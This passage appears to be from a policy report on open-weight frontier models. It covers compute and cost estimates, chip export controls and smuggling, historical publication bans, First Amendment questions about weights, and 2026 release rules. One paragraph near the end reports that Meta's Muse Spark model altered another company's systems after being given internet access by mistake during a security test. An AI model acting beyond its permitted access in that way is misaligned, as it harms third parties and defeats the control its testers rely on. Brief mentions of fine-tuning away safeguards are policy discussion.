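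### Training, fine-tuning and running

Researchers measure training in FLOP, or single arithmetic operations. For each token, a model in training performs about six operations per active weight, two to make a prediction and four to work out the adjustments:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Kimi K2 has 32 billion active parameters and, according to the *Kimi K2* report, was trained on 15.5 trillion tokens, which required about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Moonshot then trained the model on about 15 trillion more tokens to make its successor, described in *Kimi K2.5* (2026), bringing the total to about 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. NVIDIA (2026) lists 104 billion active parameters for Kimi K3 but gives the size of its training data as undisclosed, so nobody outside Moonshot can make the same estimate.

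Olmo 3 gives a rough basis for pricing larger runs. By the same rule, its pre-training and extensions took about 1.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP. They used 1,024 H100 processors for 47 days, which costs $2.3 million at two dollars per processor-hour. At that rate, a run of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP would cost about $11 million and a run of 5 × 10²⁶ about $1.1 billion. Newer chips would lower both figures, and failed experiments would raise them. Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, warn that developers can make a model look cheap by counting only part of the work, which is also a problem for laws that apply above a compute threshold. Their example is DeepSeek-V3, whose reported cost of less than $6 million left out the cost of the stronger model that served as its teacher. An imitator with a good recipe can skip many of the original experiments, so its bill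 should be closer to the cost of the final run.

Fine-tuning is far cheaper than pre-training. O'Brien and colleagues' attempt to restore filtered biology knowledge cost about $70, though on a model with only 6.9 billion parameters. Fine-tuning Kimi K3 would cost much more, because the processors must hold the whole model and training needs extra memory for every weight it changes. Developers often save memory by freezing the original weights and training a small set of added ones. LMSYS's *SGLang and Miles Add Day-0 Support for Kimi K3* (2026) announced a reinforcement learning tool for the model on the day Moonshot published the weights. Someone who has only the recipe must first pay for pre-training.

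### How long the cost of training delays an imitator

Suppose a developer used C FLOP to train a model, and an imitator who has the recipe can afford only B. Better algorithms reduce the computation needed for the same capability by a factor of g each year, so after t years the imitator needs C / gᵗ. Setting this equal to B gives the delay:

t = ln(C/B) / ln(g)

For example, let C be 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a hypothetical figure for a large closed model, and let B be 5 × 10²⁴, slightly less than the total for Kimi K2.5. The imitator then has a hundredth of the original compute. If g is 3, the delay is ln(100) / ln(3), or about 4.2 years. It falls to 2.6 years if g is 6 and to 1.7 years if g is 16.

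The result depends heavily on g, and researchers disagree about its value. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses a rate of about 3, from a 2024 study. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of 2 to 6, also from 2024 research. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated efficiency gains by combining the scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks into one scale of capability. One of their analyses has a median of nearly 10, but they consider it unreliable. At the low end, Moonshot AI says that its Kimi K3 turns compute into capability about 2.5 times as efficiently as Kimi K2, which came out a year earlier. A rate of 16 is well above all of these and is best read as a worst case for anyone counting on the delay.

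A single value of g may also mislead, because algorithmic gains depend on the size of the training run. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that gains over about a decade were 3,360-fold for large runs, an average of 2.3-fold per year, but could be as low as 20-fold, or about 1.35-fold per year, for tiny runs of 10¹⁶ FLOP. On a log scale, nearly three-quarters of the improvement for large runs came from the switch to the transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. Everyone has already made that switch, so the past decade's average is a weak guide to the next few years.

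All these estimates also describe the field as a whole. An outsider benefits only from improvements it discovers or learns from others, so its g is lower when leading developers keep their methods secret. Suppose the field improves sixfold per year and an outsider misses half of that improvement because of secrecy, again measured in logarithms. The outsider's g is then √6, or about 2.4, and a hundredfold gap takes 5.1 years to close instead of 2.6. Publishing recipes therefore helps even people who don't yet have enough compute to follow them. For instance, developers can use the methods in Moonshot's reports on its optimiser and the architecture of Kimi K3 to reduce the compute their next training run needs.

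### What the formula leaves out

The formula assumes that the imitator's compute budget never grows. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that hardware improvements let a dollar buy about 1.3 times as much computation each year, and a successful company can also raise more money. The compute used for the largest models has also grown, by about fivefold per year according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The table applies both rates to the hundredfold gap.

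| Yearly efficiency gain (g) | Delay with a fixed budget | Delay if hardware improves 1.3-fold per year | Growth in frontier training compute during the fixed-budget delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 4.2 years | 3.4 years | About 850-fold |
| 6 | 2.6 years | 2.2 years | About 60-fold |
| 16 | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | About 15-fold |

By the time the imitator can afford to reproduce the original model, the leading developers will probably have something much better, since they also benefit from improved algorithms. That lead matters a great deal in a race between companies or states, but it is less reassuring for dangerous skills such as exploit development, where an older model may be good enough.

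The formula also leaves out the months that training takes, the data and skill that an imitator may lack, and distillation, which can reduce the compute needed. The measured lag suggests that such factors matter. If g is between 3 and 6, better algorithms alone could explain a lag of four to seven months only if the imitator had roughly 35% to 70% of the original compute. If Chinese developers have less than that, the rest must come from distillation, good post-training or benchmarks that overstate their models' abilities.

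### The hardware needed to run a large model

Someone who downloads Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 avoids the cost of training but still needs enough memory to hold its 2.8 trillion parameters. At 4 bits each, they take up 1.4 terabytes, which would fill ten of NVIDIA's H200s, a common data-centre processor with 141 gigabytes of memory. The actual file is 1.56 terabytes, and the model needs more memory for the text it is processing. Before the release, the team behind vLLM, a free program for running language models, estimated that Kimi K3 would need at least 1.68 terabytes. They recommend 16 H200s in two servers. NVIDIA's instructions for running the model list 32 H200s.

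The model needs this much memory even though it uses only a small part of its weights at a time. Kimi K3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means most of its weights are divided into blocks called experts. It activates 16 of its 896 experts for each token. This reduces the arithmetic, but the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory. Newer chips with more memory help. According to vLLM's *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), the model barely fits on one server with eight NVIDIA B300 processors.

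At $2 per processor-hour, 16 H200s cost $32 an hour, or less than $800 a day. Few hobbyists would pay that for long, but a criminal group could. People who don't mind a company seeing their requests don't need their own hardware. They can use Moonshot's service, which charges $15 per million tokens of output, or another host that runs the model.

Running costs also fall after release, as other programmers improve the software. vLLM initially ran Kimi K3 at 118 tokens per second for a single user on 16 of NVIDIA's GB300 processors. Its developers then raised the speed to 370 tokens per second by adding a small draft model that guesses several tokens ahead, which Kimi K3 checks all at once. The draft model was free to download from the day the weights came out. An independent programmer also sped up some code that Moonshot had published, and the vLLM team tested and adopted the improvement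 within a day.

### Smaller models catch up

Training a smaller model to do the same work reduces hardware needs more lastingly than using better software to speed up a large one. The largest *K2-Horizon* model has 375 billion parameters, which at 4 bits each would take up 188 gigabytes and fit on two H200s. Its developers report that it competes with strong open-weight models and beat GPT-5.6 Terra, a closed model, on one test of work with software tools. It did much worse than GLM-5.2 on research-level physics, so a small model may match a larger one at some tasks long before it does at others.

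The gap can close much sooner for a single skill. Hugging Face trained a seven-billion-parameter model, small enough to run on an ordinary gaming computer, on R1's solutions. It did far better on the AIME, a math competition, than DeepSeek's V3-Base had done before reasoning training, although V3-Base is almost a hundred times larger.

The delay formula gives a rough estimate of how long broader abilities might take to reach smaller models. Under a common rule for allocating training compute, developers increase parameters and tokens in equal proportion, so a model one-tenth the size uses one-hundredth of the compute. The smaller model would then take the same 4.2 years at g = 3, or 2.6 years at g = 6, to match the larger one. For Kimi K3, one-tenth is 280 billion parameters, or 140 gigabytes, which is almost exactly the memory of one H200. Smaller models could catch up sooner, because developers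 who want a cheap model often train it on more data than the rule recommends or distil a larger one.

### How chip export controls affect the imitator's budget

US export controls aim to reduce B. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, and it tightened the rules a year later. Under the delay formula, halving an imitator's compute adds about seven and a half months if g is 3 and less than five months if g is 6. A tenfold cut adds about two years if g is 3. The benefit therefore depends on how much compute the controls withhold from developers who would use it for training.

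China's own factories cannot yet replace the missing chips. The Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank that supports the controls, calculates that even a hundredfold increase in Huawei's production by 2027 would leave the company with less than half of NVIDIA's output. Chinese developers also appear to be short of processors. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* reports that Moonshot had to stop accepting new subscribers after launching Kimi K3. But the controls are only one reason for the shortage. Kyle Chan told a US congressional committee in April 2026 that Chinese developers were also short of capital. Alibaba planned to invest about $53 billion in AI over three years, while Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft planned to spend $650 billion in 2026 alone. Much of that spending gap would remain without the controls.

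The rules have left legal routes open. NVIDIA designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with them, and had sold hundreds of thousands to Chinese customers by early 2025, according to Brookings. DeepSeek optimised its models for that chip. The US government restricted the H20 in April 2025 but relented in July. It has since allowed exports of the more powerful H200, though not of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell generation, according to Asia Times. Some of the shortage is China's own choice. Chinese customs then blocked the H200 because the government wants the country's data centres to use domestic chips, and by April 2026 NVIDIA had earned nothing from H200 sales to China, according to AI Central.

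Smuggling has made up for a large part of the shortfall. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought chips equivalent to about 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of the country's AI compute. The estimate combines two methods. One adds up alleged diversions from indictments and press investigations, then allows for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of black-market sellers in China by their likely sales. The two methods gave about 530,000 and 700,000. The 90% range for the combined estimate is wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million, mainly because nobody knows how much smuggling goes undetected. In September, C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, identified three routes, including direct purchases by Chinese universities and research institutes.

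At the per-chip speed of Olmo 3's training, 660,000 H100s could complete a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in about a month. Smuggling has therefore brought in enough chips for such a run, but they are spread among many owners, who also need them to serve customers. The controls may do more to prevent any one company from gathering enough chips in one place than to limit the country's total.

Renting avoids that problem because a foreign data centre can offer thousands of connected processors at once. Alibaba and ByteDance have trained models in data centres in Singapore and Malaysia, according to a Financial Times report summarised by TechSpot. Asia Times describes four engineers who flew from Beijing to Kuala Lumpur with hard drives full of training data and rented about 300 NVIDIA servers. If each server held eight chips comparable to the H100, the servers could have performed 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the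 whole budget in the earlier example, in about three months.

Chinese developers could still legally rent Nvidia chips in August 2026, when a US agency began to map these rentals, according to The Next Web's *The US is mapping how China rents the Nvidia chips it cannot buy*. By late November, the US had reportedly begun to limit them. Governments can cut off rented compute more easily than smuggled chips, because it comes from a company that they can put pressure on and that can check who its customers are. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese developers who rent Nvidia's latest systems do not own the capacity they rely on.

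No one knows what Chinese developers would have achieved without the controls, but the available figures allow a rough estimate. If 660,000 H100-equivalents are a third of China's compute, the total was about two million. The Council on Foreign Relations considers a case in which the US exports three million H200s in a year. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100, so this would raise the total to five million, or 2.5 times as much. If a developer's compute grew in proportion, its delay would shrink by about ten months at g = 3 and six months at g = 6. Withholding that many chips would therefore delay such a developer by about as long as the current lag in cyber skills.

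Anthropic's Dario Amodei expects more from the controls, arguing that China cannot build more powerful models than the US without American chips. No Chinese open-weight model has yet overtaken the best closed ones, which is consistent with his argument, but the difference in spending could also explain it. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that controls delay competitors but denies that they can still determine who leads, because developers around the world now build on one another's open models. The controls could even backfire. If scarcity pushes Chinese developers to find more efficient methods, and they publish them, g rises for everyone while B falls only for China. Tom's Hardware's *China's 2.8-trillion-parameter Kimi K3 beats Claude Fable 5 in Frontend Code Arena* (2026) cites Bank of America analysts who saw Kimi K3 as proof that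 new architectures and large-scale pre-training can still produce big improvements despite limited compute.

Chip controls have much less effect on people who only want to run a published model. One black-market seller quoted by Epoch AI said companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time. That many chips could run several copies of Kimi K3, whereas training a model with 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP in 100 days would take about 220,000 H100s.

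## Have governments been able to stop technical knowledge from being published?

Chip controls slow down people who need to train a model, but to keep a training paper or a file of weights off the internet, a government has to stop someone from publishing it. US officials have tried to stop publication of the design of the hydrogen bomb, encryption software, research on a dangerous flu virus and files for 3D-printing guns, but the material became public every time. How long that took, and how much it mattered, depended on how many people already had the information and what else they needed to use it.

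### The hydrogen bomb article

In early 1979 The Progressive, a political magazine in Wisconsin, was about to print an article by the journalist Howard Morland that explained how a hydrogen bomb works. The government offered to rewrite it without the secret parts, but the magazine refused. On 9 March federal judge Robert Warren temporarily banned publication. According to *The H-Bomb Case*, the US government had never before censored a publication on national security grounds. Later that month Warren extended the ban with a preliminary injunction, which would last until the case was decided.

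His legal basis was the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which restricts all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons unless the government has declassified it. Because the definition covers data from any source, the Act could apply to a journalist who had worked out the design without seeing a secret document. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), Warren accepted that the article was probably not a do-it-yourself guide, since a hydrogen bomb requires a large industry and skilled scientists. But he thought it could help a medium-sized country move faster by giving it "a ticket to by-pass blind alleys". As an example, he cited French physicists in the late 1930s who left part of the nuclear chain reaction out of their equation, a mistake no nuclear physicist noticed for about a year.

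DeepSeek's R1 paper helped its readers in much the same way, because they learned from it which experiments to skip. The useful part of a publication can also be very short. According to a statement filed in the Progressive case and reproduced in *The United States vs. The Progressive*, eleven lines of Morland's manuscript contained the basic secret of the bomb. The statement also suggested that many competent scientists could have reached the same result from public documents.

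According to the U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin's later ruling in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979), the magazine's lawyers soon argued that "the secret is out" because the three key concepts were already public. The injunction stayed in force until September, when a Madison newspaper printed a letter in which Charles Hansen, a computer programmer, described what he had worked out for himself. The government then gave up, and the magazine ran the article in November 1979, as MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc* recounts. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days.

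The article's effect on the spread of hydrogen bombs is much harder to see. Five countries had them in 1979. India claimed to have tested one in 1998, and North Korea in 2017. These delays of about two and four decades suggest that the main obstacle was a lack of nuclear material and industry, and that neither the ban nor its failure made much difference.

### Encryption software

In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email. Other people put it on the internet, and it soon reached users abroad. US law at the time classed strong encryption as a munition, so exporting it required a licence from the State Department. The federal government investigated Zimmermann for about three years and dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him. By then people all over the world were using PGP.

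The export rules treated printed code more leniently than electronic code. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995, and volunteers in Europe later scanned the printed code of a newer version and rebuilt the program from it. After the Commerce Department took over the controls at the end of 1996, it told Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, that he could export a textbook chapter containing encryption code on paper but would need a licence to export the same chapter in electronic form.

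The controls had more effect on companies with products to sell. Netscape offered a web browser with strong encryption in the United States and a weakened version abroad, and in 1995 a French researcher broke a message encrypted at the weaker level in about eight days. The Commerce Department did not remove most of the restrictions until January 2000, when it also allowed programmers to publish encryption source code online after notifying the government. The controls thus delayed strong encryption for ordinary foreign customers by about five years, although anyone determined to get it could download PGP.

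### The bird flu papers

The Federation of American Scientists, which submitted a brief in the Progressive case, warned that other fields, such as recombinant DNA research, might one day produce findings too dangerous to publish. It also suggested that the two sides would do better to settle out of court.

Something close to this happened in 2011, when teams led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin altered the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a stand-in for humans. That December, a US advisory board on biosecurity recommended that the journals *Science* and *Nature* print the conclusions but leave out the details needed to repeat the work. The board could not force anyone to comply, but the journals and the researchers held the papers back. Flu researchers also agreed to suspend this kind of experiment,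 and the pause lasted about a year.

The plan for partial publication failed because nobody had a practical way to give the missing details to the scientists and health officials who needed them without giving them to everyone. In February 2012 a meeting at the World Health Organization favoured full publication, and in March the advisory board changed its mind after reading revised versions. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June. The Dutch government used a legal tool that the board lacked, requiring Fouchier to obtain an export licence before he sent his revised manuscript to the journal. He obtained one under protest.

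A recommendation with no legal force therefore delayed publication by four to six months, almost as long as the injunction against The Progressive lasted. It worked because only two teams, two journals and the public bodies that paid for the research had to agree. Developers of open-weight models are more numerous, compete with one another and work under rival governments.

### Files for printed guns

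In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a group in Texas, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot pistol made mostly on a 3D printer. Within days the State Department told the group to take the files down because foreigners could download them, which might count as an unlicensed export of arms data. By then people had downloaded the files about 100,000 times, and copies were circulating on file-sharing sites.

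Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, refused to suspend the controls during the case, reasoning that a wrongful ban would harm the group only temporarily, whereas publication would be permanent. It did not decide whether the files were protected speech. The government settled in 2018 and agreed to let the group publish, but several states objected and a federal judge in Seattle blocked the release. The lawsuits kept the files off the group's own website for most of these years, but anyone could find them elsewhere.

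### How far the comparison with AI holds

| Case | Legal means | Delay before the material was public | What a user still needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrogen bomb article | Court injunction | More than six months | Nuclear material, heavy industry, scientists |
| Encryption software | Export licences | Almost none for PGP, about five years for exported browsers | A personal computer |
| Bird flu papers | Advisory recommendation, Dutch export licence | Four to six months | A virus laboratory and trained staff |
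| Printed guns | Export licences | Almost none | A 3D printer and ammunition |

These cases are well known because secrecy failed, so they cannot show how often it fails. Governments have kept many details of their own weapons secret for decades. In all four disputes, private citizens or university researchers already had the information and wanted to publish it, as is also the case with most AI models.

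A training recipe is most like Morland's article, because it saves the reader time but the reader still has to build the thing it describes. That remaining barrier is much weaker for AI, however. Companies rent out processors by the hour, while plutonium has no such market, and better algorithms keep reducing the number of processors an imitator needs. Even a hundredfold shortage of compute would cause an estimated delay of only three to four years or so, as discussed above, whereas decades passed between Morland's article and the next claimed hydrogen bombs.

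Published weights are closer to PGP or the gun files, since the download is the working product. But PGP ran on the personal computers of 1991, whereas Kimi K3 needs about 16 data-centre processors. A very large model would therefore reach individuals more slowly than PGP did, but it would reach companies or states no more slowly. PGP is a better guide to how small models that run on a home computer would spread.

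The encryption case is also a poor guide to whether publication will turn out well. Supporters of open models often cite it because the feared disaster did not happen and strong encryption now protects online payments and private messages. But encryption mostly protects its user, while a model that can write exploits also helps people attack others, so releasing one could do harm even if releasing PGP did not.

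### Prior restraint

US law makes it much harder to stop a publication than to punish someone for it afterwards. Courts presume that a prior restraint, an order or licensing rule that prevents speech in advance, violates the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech and of the press. In 1931 the Supreme Court recognised a narrow exception for matters such as troop movements in wartime. In 1971 it refused to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of US policy in Vietnam.

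Warren placed the bomb article within that exception. He wrote that the Pentagon Papers described past events, and that the government had shown little danger from publishing them beyond embarrassment. Most importantly, Congress had passed a law that specifically covered nuclear data. He also relied on what he called the "disparity of risk". If he wrongly stopped the magazine, a later court could correct the mistake, but wrongly letting it publish might lead to nuclear war. Anyone who wants to stop the release of a dangerous model could make the same argument, since nobody can recall published weights.

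The government would find it difficult to win that argument against a training paper. Congress has passed no equivalent of the Atomic Energy Act for AI, and a general method such as R1's does not threaten the direct and immediate harm that Warren required. His decision is also a weak precedent, because the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule on it. A paper is plainly expression, because its authors write it to explain something to other people. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025), an analysis of the legal risks of licensing AI models, therefore treats research papers as clearly protected.

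### Why courts have treated source code as speech

Source code is a harder case because a person can read it and a computer can run it. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program he had written, and the State Department told him he needed a licence. He sued with the help of the EFF, a US organisation that campaigns for digital rights. In 1999 a panel of another federal appeals court, the Ninth Circuit, ruled 2–1 in his favour. The majority held that his source code was speech because programmers use code to communicate ideas precisely. It also held that the licensing system was an unlawful prior restraint because officials could refuse a licence for almost any reason, with no firm deadline for deciding and no review by a court.

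The court later withdrew that opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the panel could decide. The ruling in Junger's lawsuit still stands. In 2000 the Sixth Circuit agreed that source code is protected because people use it to exchange ideas about programming, but said judges should also consider what the code does when they decide whether a restriction is justified. A year later the Second Circuit accepted that a program for removing the copy protection from DVDs was speech, but upheld an order against a website that had posted it.

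These rulings protect code less than the slogan "code is speech" implies. The Garrison Center's *If the US Government Won't Respect Freedom of Speech*, an opinion piece, argues that code is speech and AI models are code, so the government may not control them. It cites the Bernstein case, but the appeal opinion in that case no longer has legal force. The DVD ruling also shows that the conclusion would not follow even if both premises were true. *The Once and Future Fable 5*, a LessWrong essay, adds that nobody designed the First Amendment for this situation, and that people will need various controls on sufficiently advanced AI to keep their sovereignty. The premise that AI models are code is also doubtful, because weights differ from source code in ways that matter to the law.

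### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein (2024) bases his case in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* on the difference between source code, which people use to express ideas to one another, and weights, which serve mainly as instructions for a machine. Volunteers could print, read and scan the source code in the PGP book, but Kimi K3's 1.56-terabyte file would fill about 312 million pages at one character per byte and 5,000 characters a page, and a reader would learn almost nothing from them. An algorithm, rather than a person, set the individual numbers during training. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* also concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

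Those who disagree start from what a language model produces. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that a developer makes expressive choices when it selects training data and decides how the model should behave. It compares these choices to the editorial control that the Supreme Court upheld in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a case about how social media companies select and arrange posts. An essay in Lawfare argues from the same ruling that laws aimed at large language models regulate pure speech and should face strict scrutiny, which requires the government to show that a law serves a compelling interest and restricts no more speech than necessary. The essay does not extend this claim to other kinds of models, such as one that plays Go.

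Barthold also relies on the right to receive information, which protects an audience wherever an idea comes from. That right could matter a great deal for Chinese models, because a foreign company abroad has no First Amendment rights. In 1965 the Supreme Court struck down a law that made Americans ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda mailed from abroad. An American who wanted to download GLM-5.3 could cite that decision.

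The two sides are partly answering different questions, because a model's answers can be protected speech even if the file that generates them is not, just as a newspaper is speech but the press that prints it is a machine. However, courts do not let governments attack speech by targeting the tools used to produce it, and in 1983 the Supreme Court overturned a special tax on newspapers' paper and ink. The outcome may therefore depend on a restriction's purpose. A rule that applied to models able to write working exploits would be easier to defend than one that applied to models with unwelcome political views. Scholars are still examining whether weights count as protected expression, including Trevino and Nikolich (2026) in *Securing the Weights*.

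A government that wants to contain frontier models has the weakest legal case for restricting training recipes, which are also the hardest thing to contain in practice. Its case for restricting weights is stronger, provided it acts before they are public.

### How publication removes an item from export control

US export rules can require a licence before someone sends sensitive software or technical knowledge abroad, but they generally exclude material that is already "published". Unclassified material counts as published once anyone can obtain it and share it without restriction, for instance in a journal or on a public website. A developer that emailed a controlled file of weights to one foreign laboratory could need a licence, but if it put the same file on Hugging Face, where that laboratory and everyone else could download it, the rules would no longer apply. A January 2025 rule on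 model weights, which the Trump administration later said it would rescind, likewise covered certain closed models but exempted any whose weights were public, as *The Open-Weight Paradox* explains.

The exclusion makes sense because controlling something that everyone can already download achieves little. Requiring people to ask permission to publish would also be a prior restraint, as the Justice Department's own lawyers warned the government in 1978 about encryption research.

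Closed models may fall outside the export rules for a different reason. An essay in the Harvard Law Review points out that the rules apply to the "release" of technology to a foreigner, and that a customer of Anthropic's Claude Fable sees only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. On this reading, the rules fit best when a developer privately hands over the weights, and they fit neither open publication nor ordinary paid access.

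The Commerce Department can make exceptions to the exclusion for published material, and it has done so for guns. Under its 2020 rule, files that are ready for a machine to make a firearm remain controlled even after someone posts them online. A similar exception for weights would keep them legally controlled after publication, but it would do little about copies already in circulation. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) argues that export controls work only at certain chokepoints because developers lose control once weights are published. To be effective, an exception would have to stop the first upload, and the government would then be deciding in advance what people may publish, as it did with Bernstein's program.

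### Vagle's proposal to license weights as if they were speech

In *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, Vagle (2026) thinks it is unclear whether model weights are speech, but argues that any licensing system for them should include First Amendment protections either way.

He starts by asking what could happen if the government relied on its existing export powers and someone sued. Dog Shirt Daily's *A Great Molasses Flood Update* summarises the dilemma. If the government lost, it would be unable to regulate the release of weights for some time, and Congress might lose interest in writing a better law. If it won, officials could restrict models with few checks. The second danger became more real in June 2026, when the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to Claude Fable 5, reportedly with as little as 90 minutes' notice. The Atlantic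 Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* criticises the order because the government never published its criteria and decided in private.

In *Freedman v. Maryland*, a 1965 film censorship case, the Supreme Court set out the protections that a licensing system for speech needs. A censor must decide within a short, fixed time. To ban a film, the censor must go to court and prove that the ban is justified, and the court must rule quickly. The *Bernstein* judges also emphasized that officials must follow clear criteria. Under these principles, a developer would submit a model's weights before release, and the government would have, for example, 30 days to test the model for abilities defined in advance. If the government objected, it would have to show a judge evidence of the danger; otherwise, the developer could publish.

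Defenders of free speech can answer that fair procedures do not entitle the government to ban protected speech. The state could censor films in *Freedman* only because obscenity falls outside the First Amendment. If weights are fully protected, a licensing system would also have to survive strict scrutiny, however quickly officials decide. The EFF sees restrictions on access to AI models as a repeat of the government's overreach on encryption and argues that they would deprive the public of the best tools without making anyone safer. A government in dispute with a developer might also misuse licensing by finding reasons to object to its models. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for foreign adversaries.

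People who worry more about misuse can object that the proposal concedes too much. If Rozenshtein is right that weights are mainly machine instructions, the government need not accept deadlines designed for films. A censor can watch a film in two hours, but testers may need weeks of fine-tuning and repeated trials to learn what a determined attacker could do with a model. A rule that allows publication when time runs out could let a dangerous model be released before testing is finished, and the release could not be undone. Courts could reduce this problem by granting extensions when early tests show a serious danger, but that would give officials some of the discretion that the *Bernstein* judges condemned.

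A US licensing system would mainly bind American developers, even if it satisfied both camps. Just Security's *Export Controls on Open-Source Models Will Not Win the AI Race* favours assessing each model's risks over export controls, which it predicts people would evade through theft or intermediaries. Those assessments would still depend on a government with authority over the developer. Moonshot AI and Z.ai publish from China, so a US licensing requirement could stop an American company from releasing a comparable model without delaying their releases.

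## Which rules apply to the release of a frontier open-weight model?

Developers in the United States and the European Union do not need permission to publish the weights of a frontier model. In October 2026 China proposed to require a licence, although officials would normally grant it automatically. The developers of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, so this proposal could affect open releases more than any American law. The main rules also differ in what they cover, and only the Chinese proposal extends to training recipes that developers keep private.

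| Rule | Status in December 2026 | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| US control on model weights (January 2025) | Abandoned in May 2025 | Closed weights, with an exemption for published ones |
| US order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026) | Withdrawn | Foreign users of a closed service |
| US testing framework (August 2026) | Voluntary | Closed models, reportedly not open-weight ones |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Developers of the largest models, open or closed |
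| EU AI Act | In force, with fines possible since August 2026 | Models offered in the EU, as weights or as a service |
| China's Announcement 48 (October 2026) | Registration in force, licensing still a draft | Weights and unpublished recipes, but not most services |

### US export controls

In January 2025 the Biden administration placed export controls on the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ FLOP. The rule exempted published weights and any closed model less powerful than the best published one, so its coverage would have shrunk as open models improved. If an open-weight model had reached the frontier, the rule would have covered hardly any closed weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before companies had to comply.

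The first US export control to take effect on a model targeted users of a closed service. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department directed Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, citing a possible way around the models' cyber safeguards. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) explains that Anthropic could not tell in real time which users were foreign, so it withdrew both models from everyone. The department soon withdrew the order, and a Shenzhen city trade bulletin, 深圳市商务发展促进中心's *贸易相关措施与法律服务周报* (2026), listed the withdrawal on 6 July.

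The order also applied to foreigners who worked at Anthropic. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue that such a ban bars most engineers at the leading US developers from using their own models, because up to 70% of the technical staff were born abroad. The share barred must be lower than that, since some of these people have become US citizens, but the order would still have disrupted the company's research.

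The order did not apply to open-weight models. A day later Z.ai released GLM-5.2 under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the model, and advertised it as available across borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser see the release as a response to the order. Z.ai must have built the model well before 12 June, so it could have adapted only the timing and the advertising. But customers had good reason to notice that the US government had cut off Fable in an evening, while no government could do the same to a copy of GLM-5.2 on a company's own servers.

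In July some US officials suggested export controls and other restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, in retaliation for the alleged distillation of American ones. Nvidia and a new group called the Little Tech Association campaigned against the idea. By mid-August the administration had apparently decided to allow the models on the US market without review, according to *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026).

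The review stems from an executive order of 2 June, which called for voluntary 30-day tests of frontier models' cyber skills before release and disclaimed any power to license models. The government was due to finish a detailed framework by 1 August. MacCarthy writes that the framework "apparently" leaves out both Chinese and American open-weight models, partly because of the industry campaign. The exclusion is best treated as unconfirmed, because his article is an opinion piece and he says little is known about the programme.

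If MacCarthy is right, a developer can avoid the review by publishing its model's weights. Meta offered its Muse Spark 1.1 model only as a service. During a security test, an outside testing company mistakenly gave the model internet access, and the model altered another company's systems. Meta plans to publish the weights of version 1.2, and MacCarthy sees no reason why publishing them should exempt that version from testing.

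Testers can remove an open-weight model's safeguards themselves and measure what the model can then do, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. Such a test is more valuable for an open-weight model than for a closed one, because the developer cannot withdraw the weights if a danger is discovered later. It is also a better reply than MacCarthy's to the usual objection that testing an open model's safeguards is pointless because users can remove them. MacCarthy replies that people can also get around a closed model's safeguards through fine-tuning or distillation. This reply is weak, because a closed developer can refuse to fine-tune its model for a suspicious customer, and distillation produces a different and usually less capable model.

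Congress had not made any such review mandatory when MacCarthy wrote. The two distillation bills that lapse in January 2027 would mainly protect closed models from imitators, which is a separate matter from what a developer may publish.

### State laws on frontier models

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and its strictest duties apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks, issue a report with each new frontier model, and tell the state about serious safety incidents.

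The law has no exemption for open-weight models. Its definition of deployment includes making a model available for others to modify or copy, so publishing the weights counts as deployment. But it doesn't forbid any particular release. A company can publish a model's weights if it judges the risk acceptable under its own plan and explains its reasoning.

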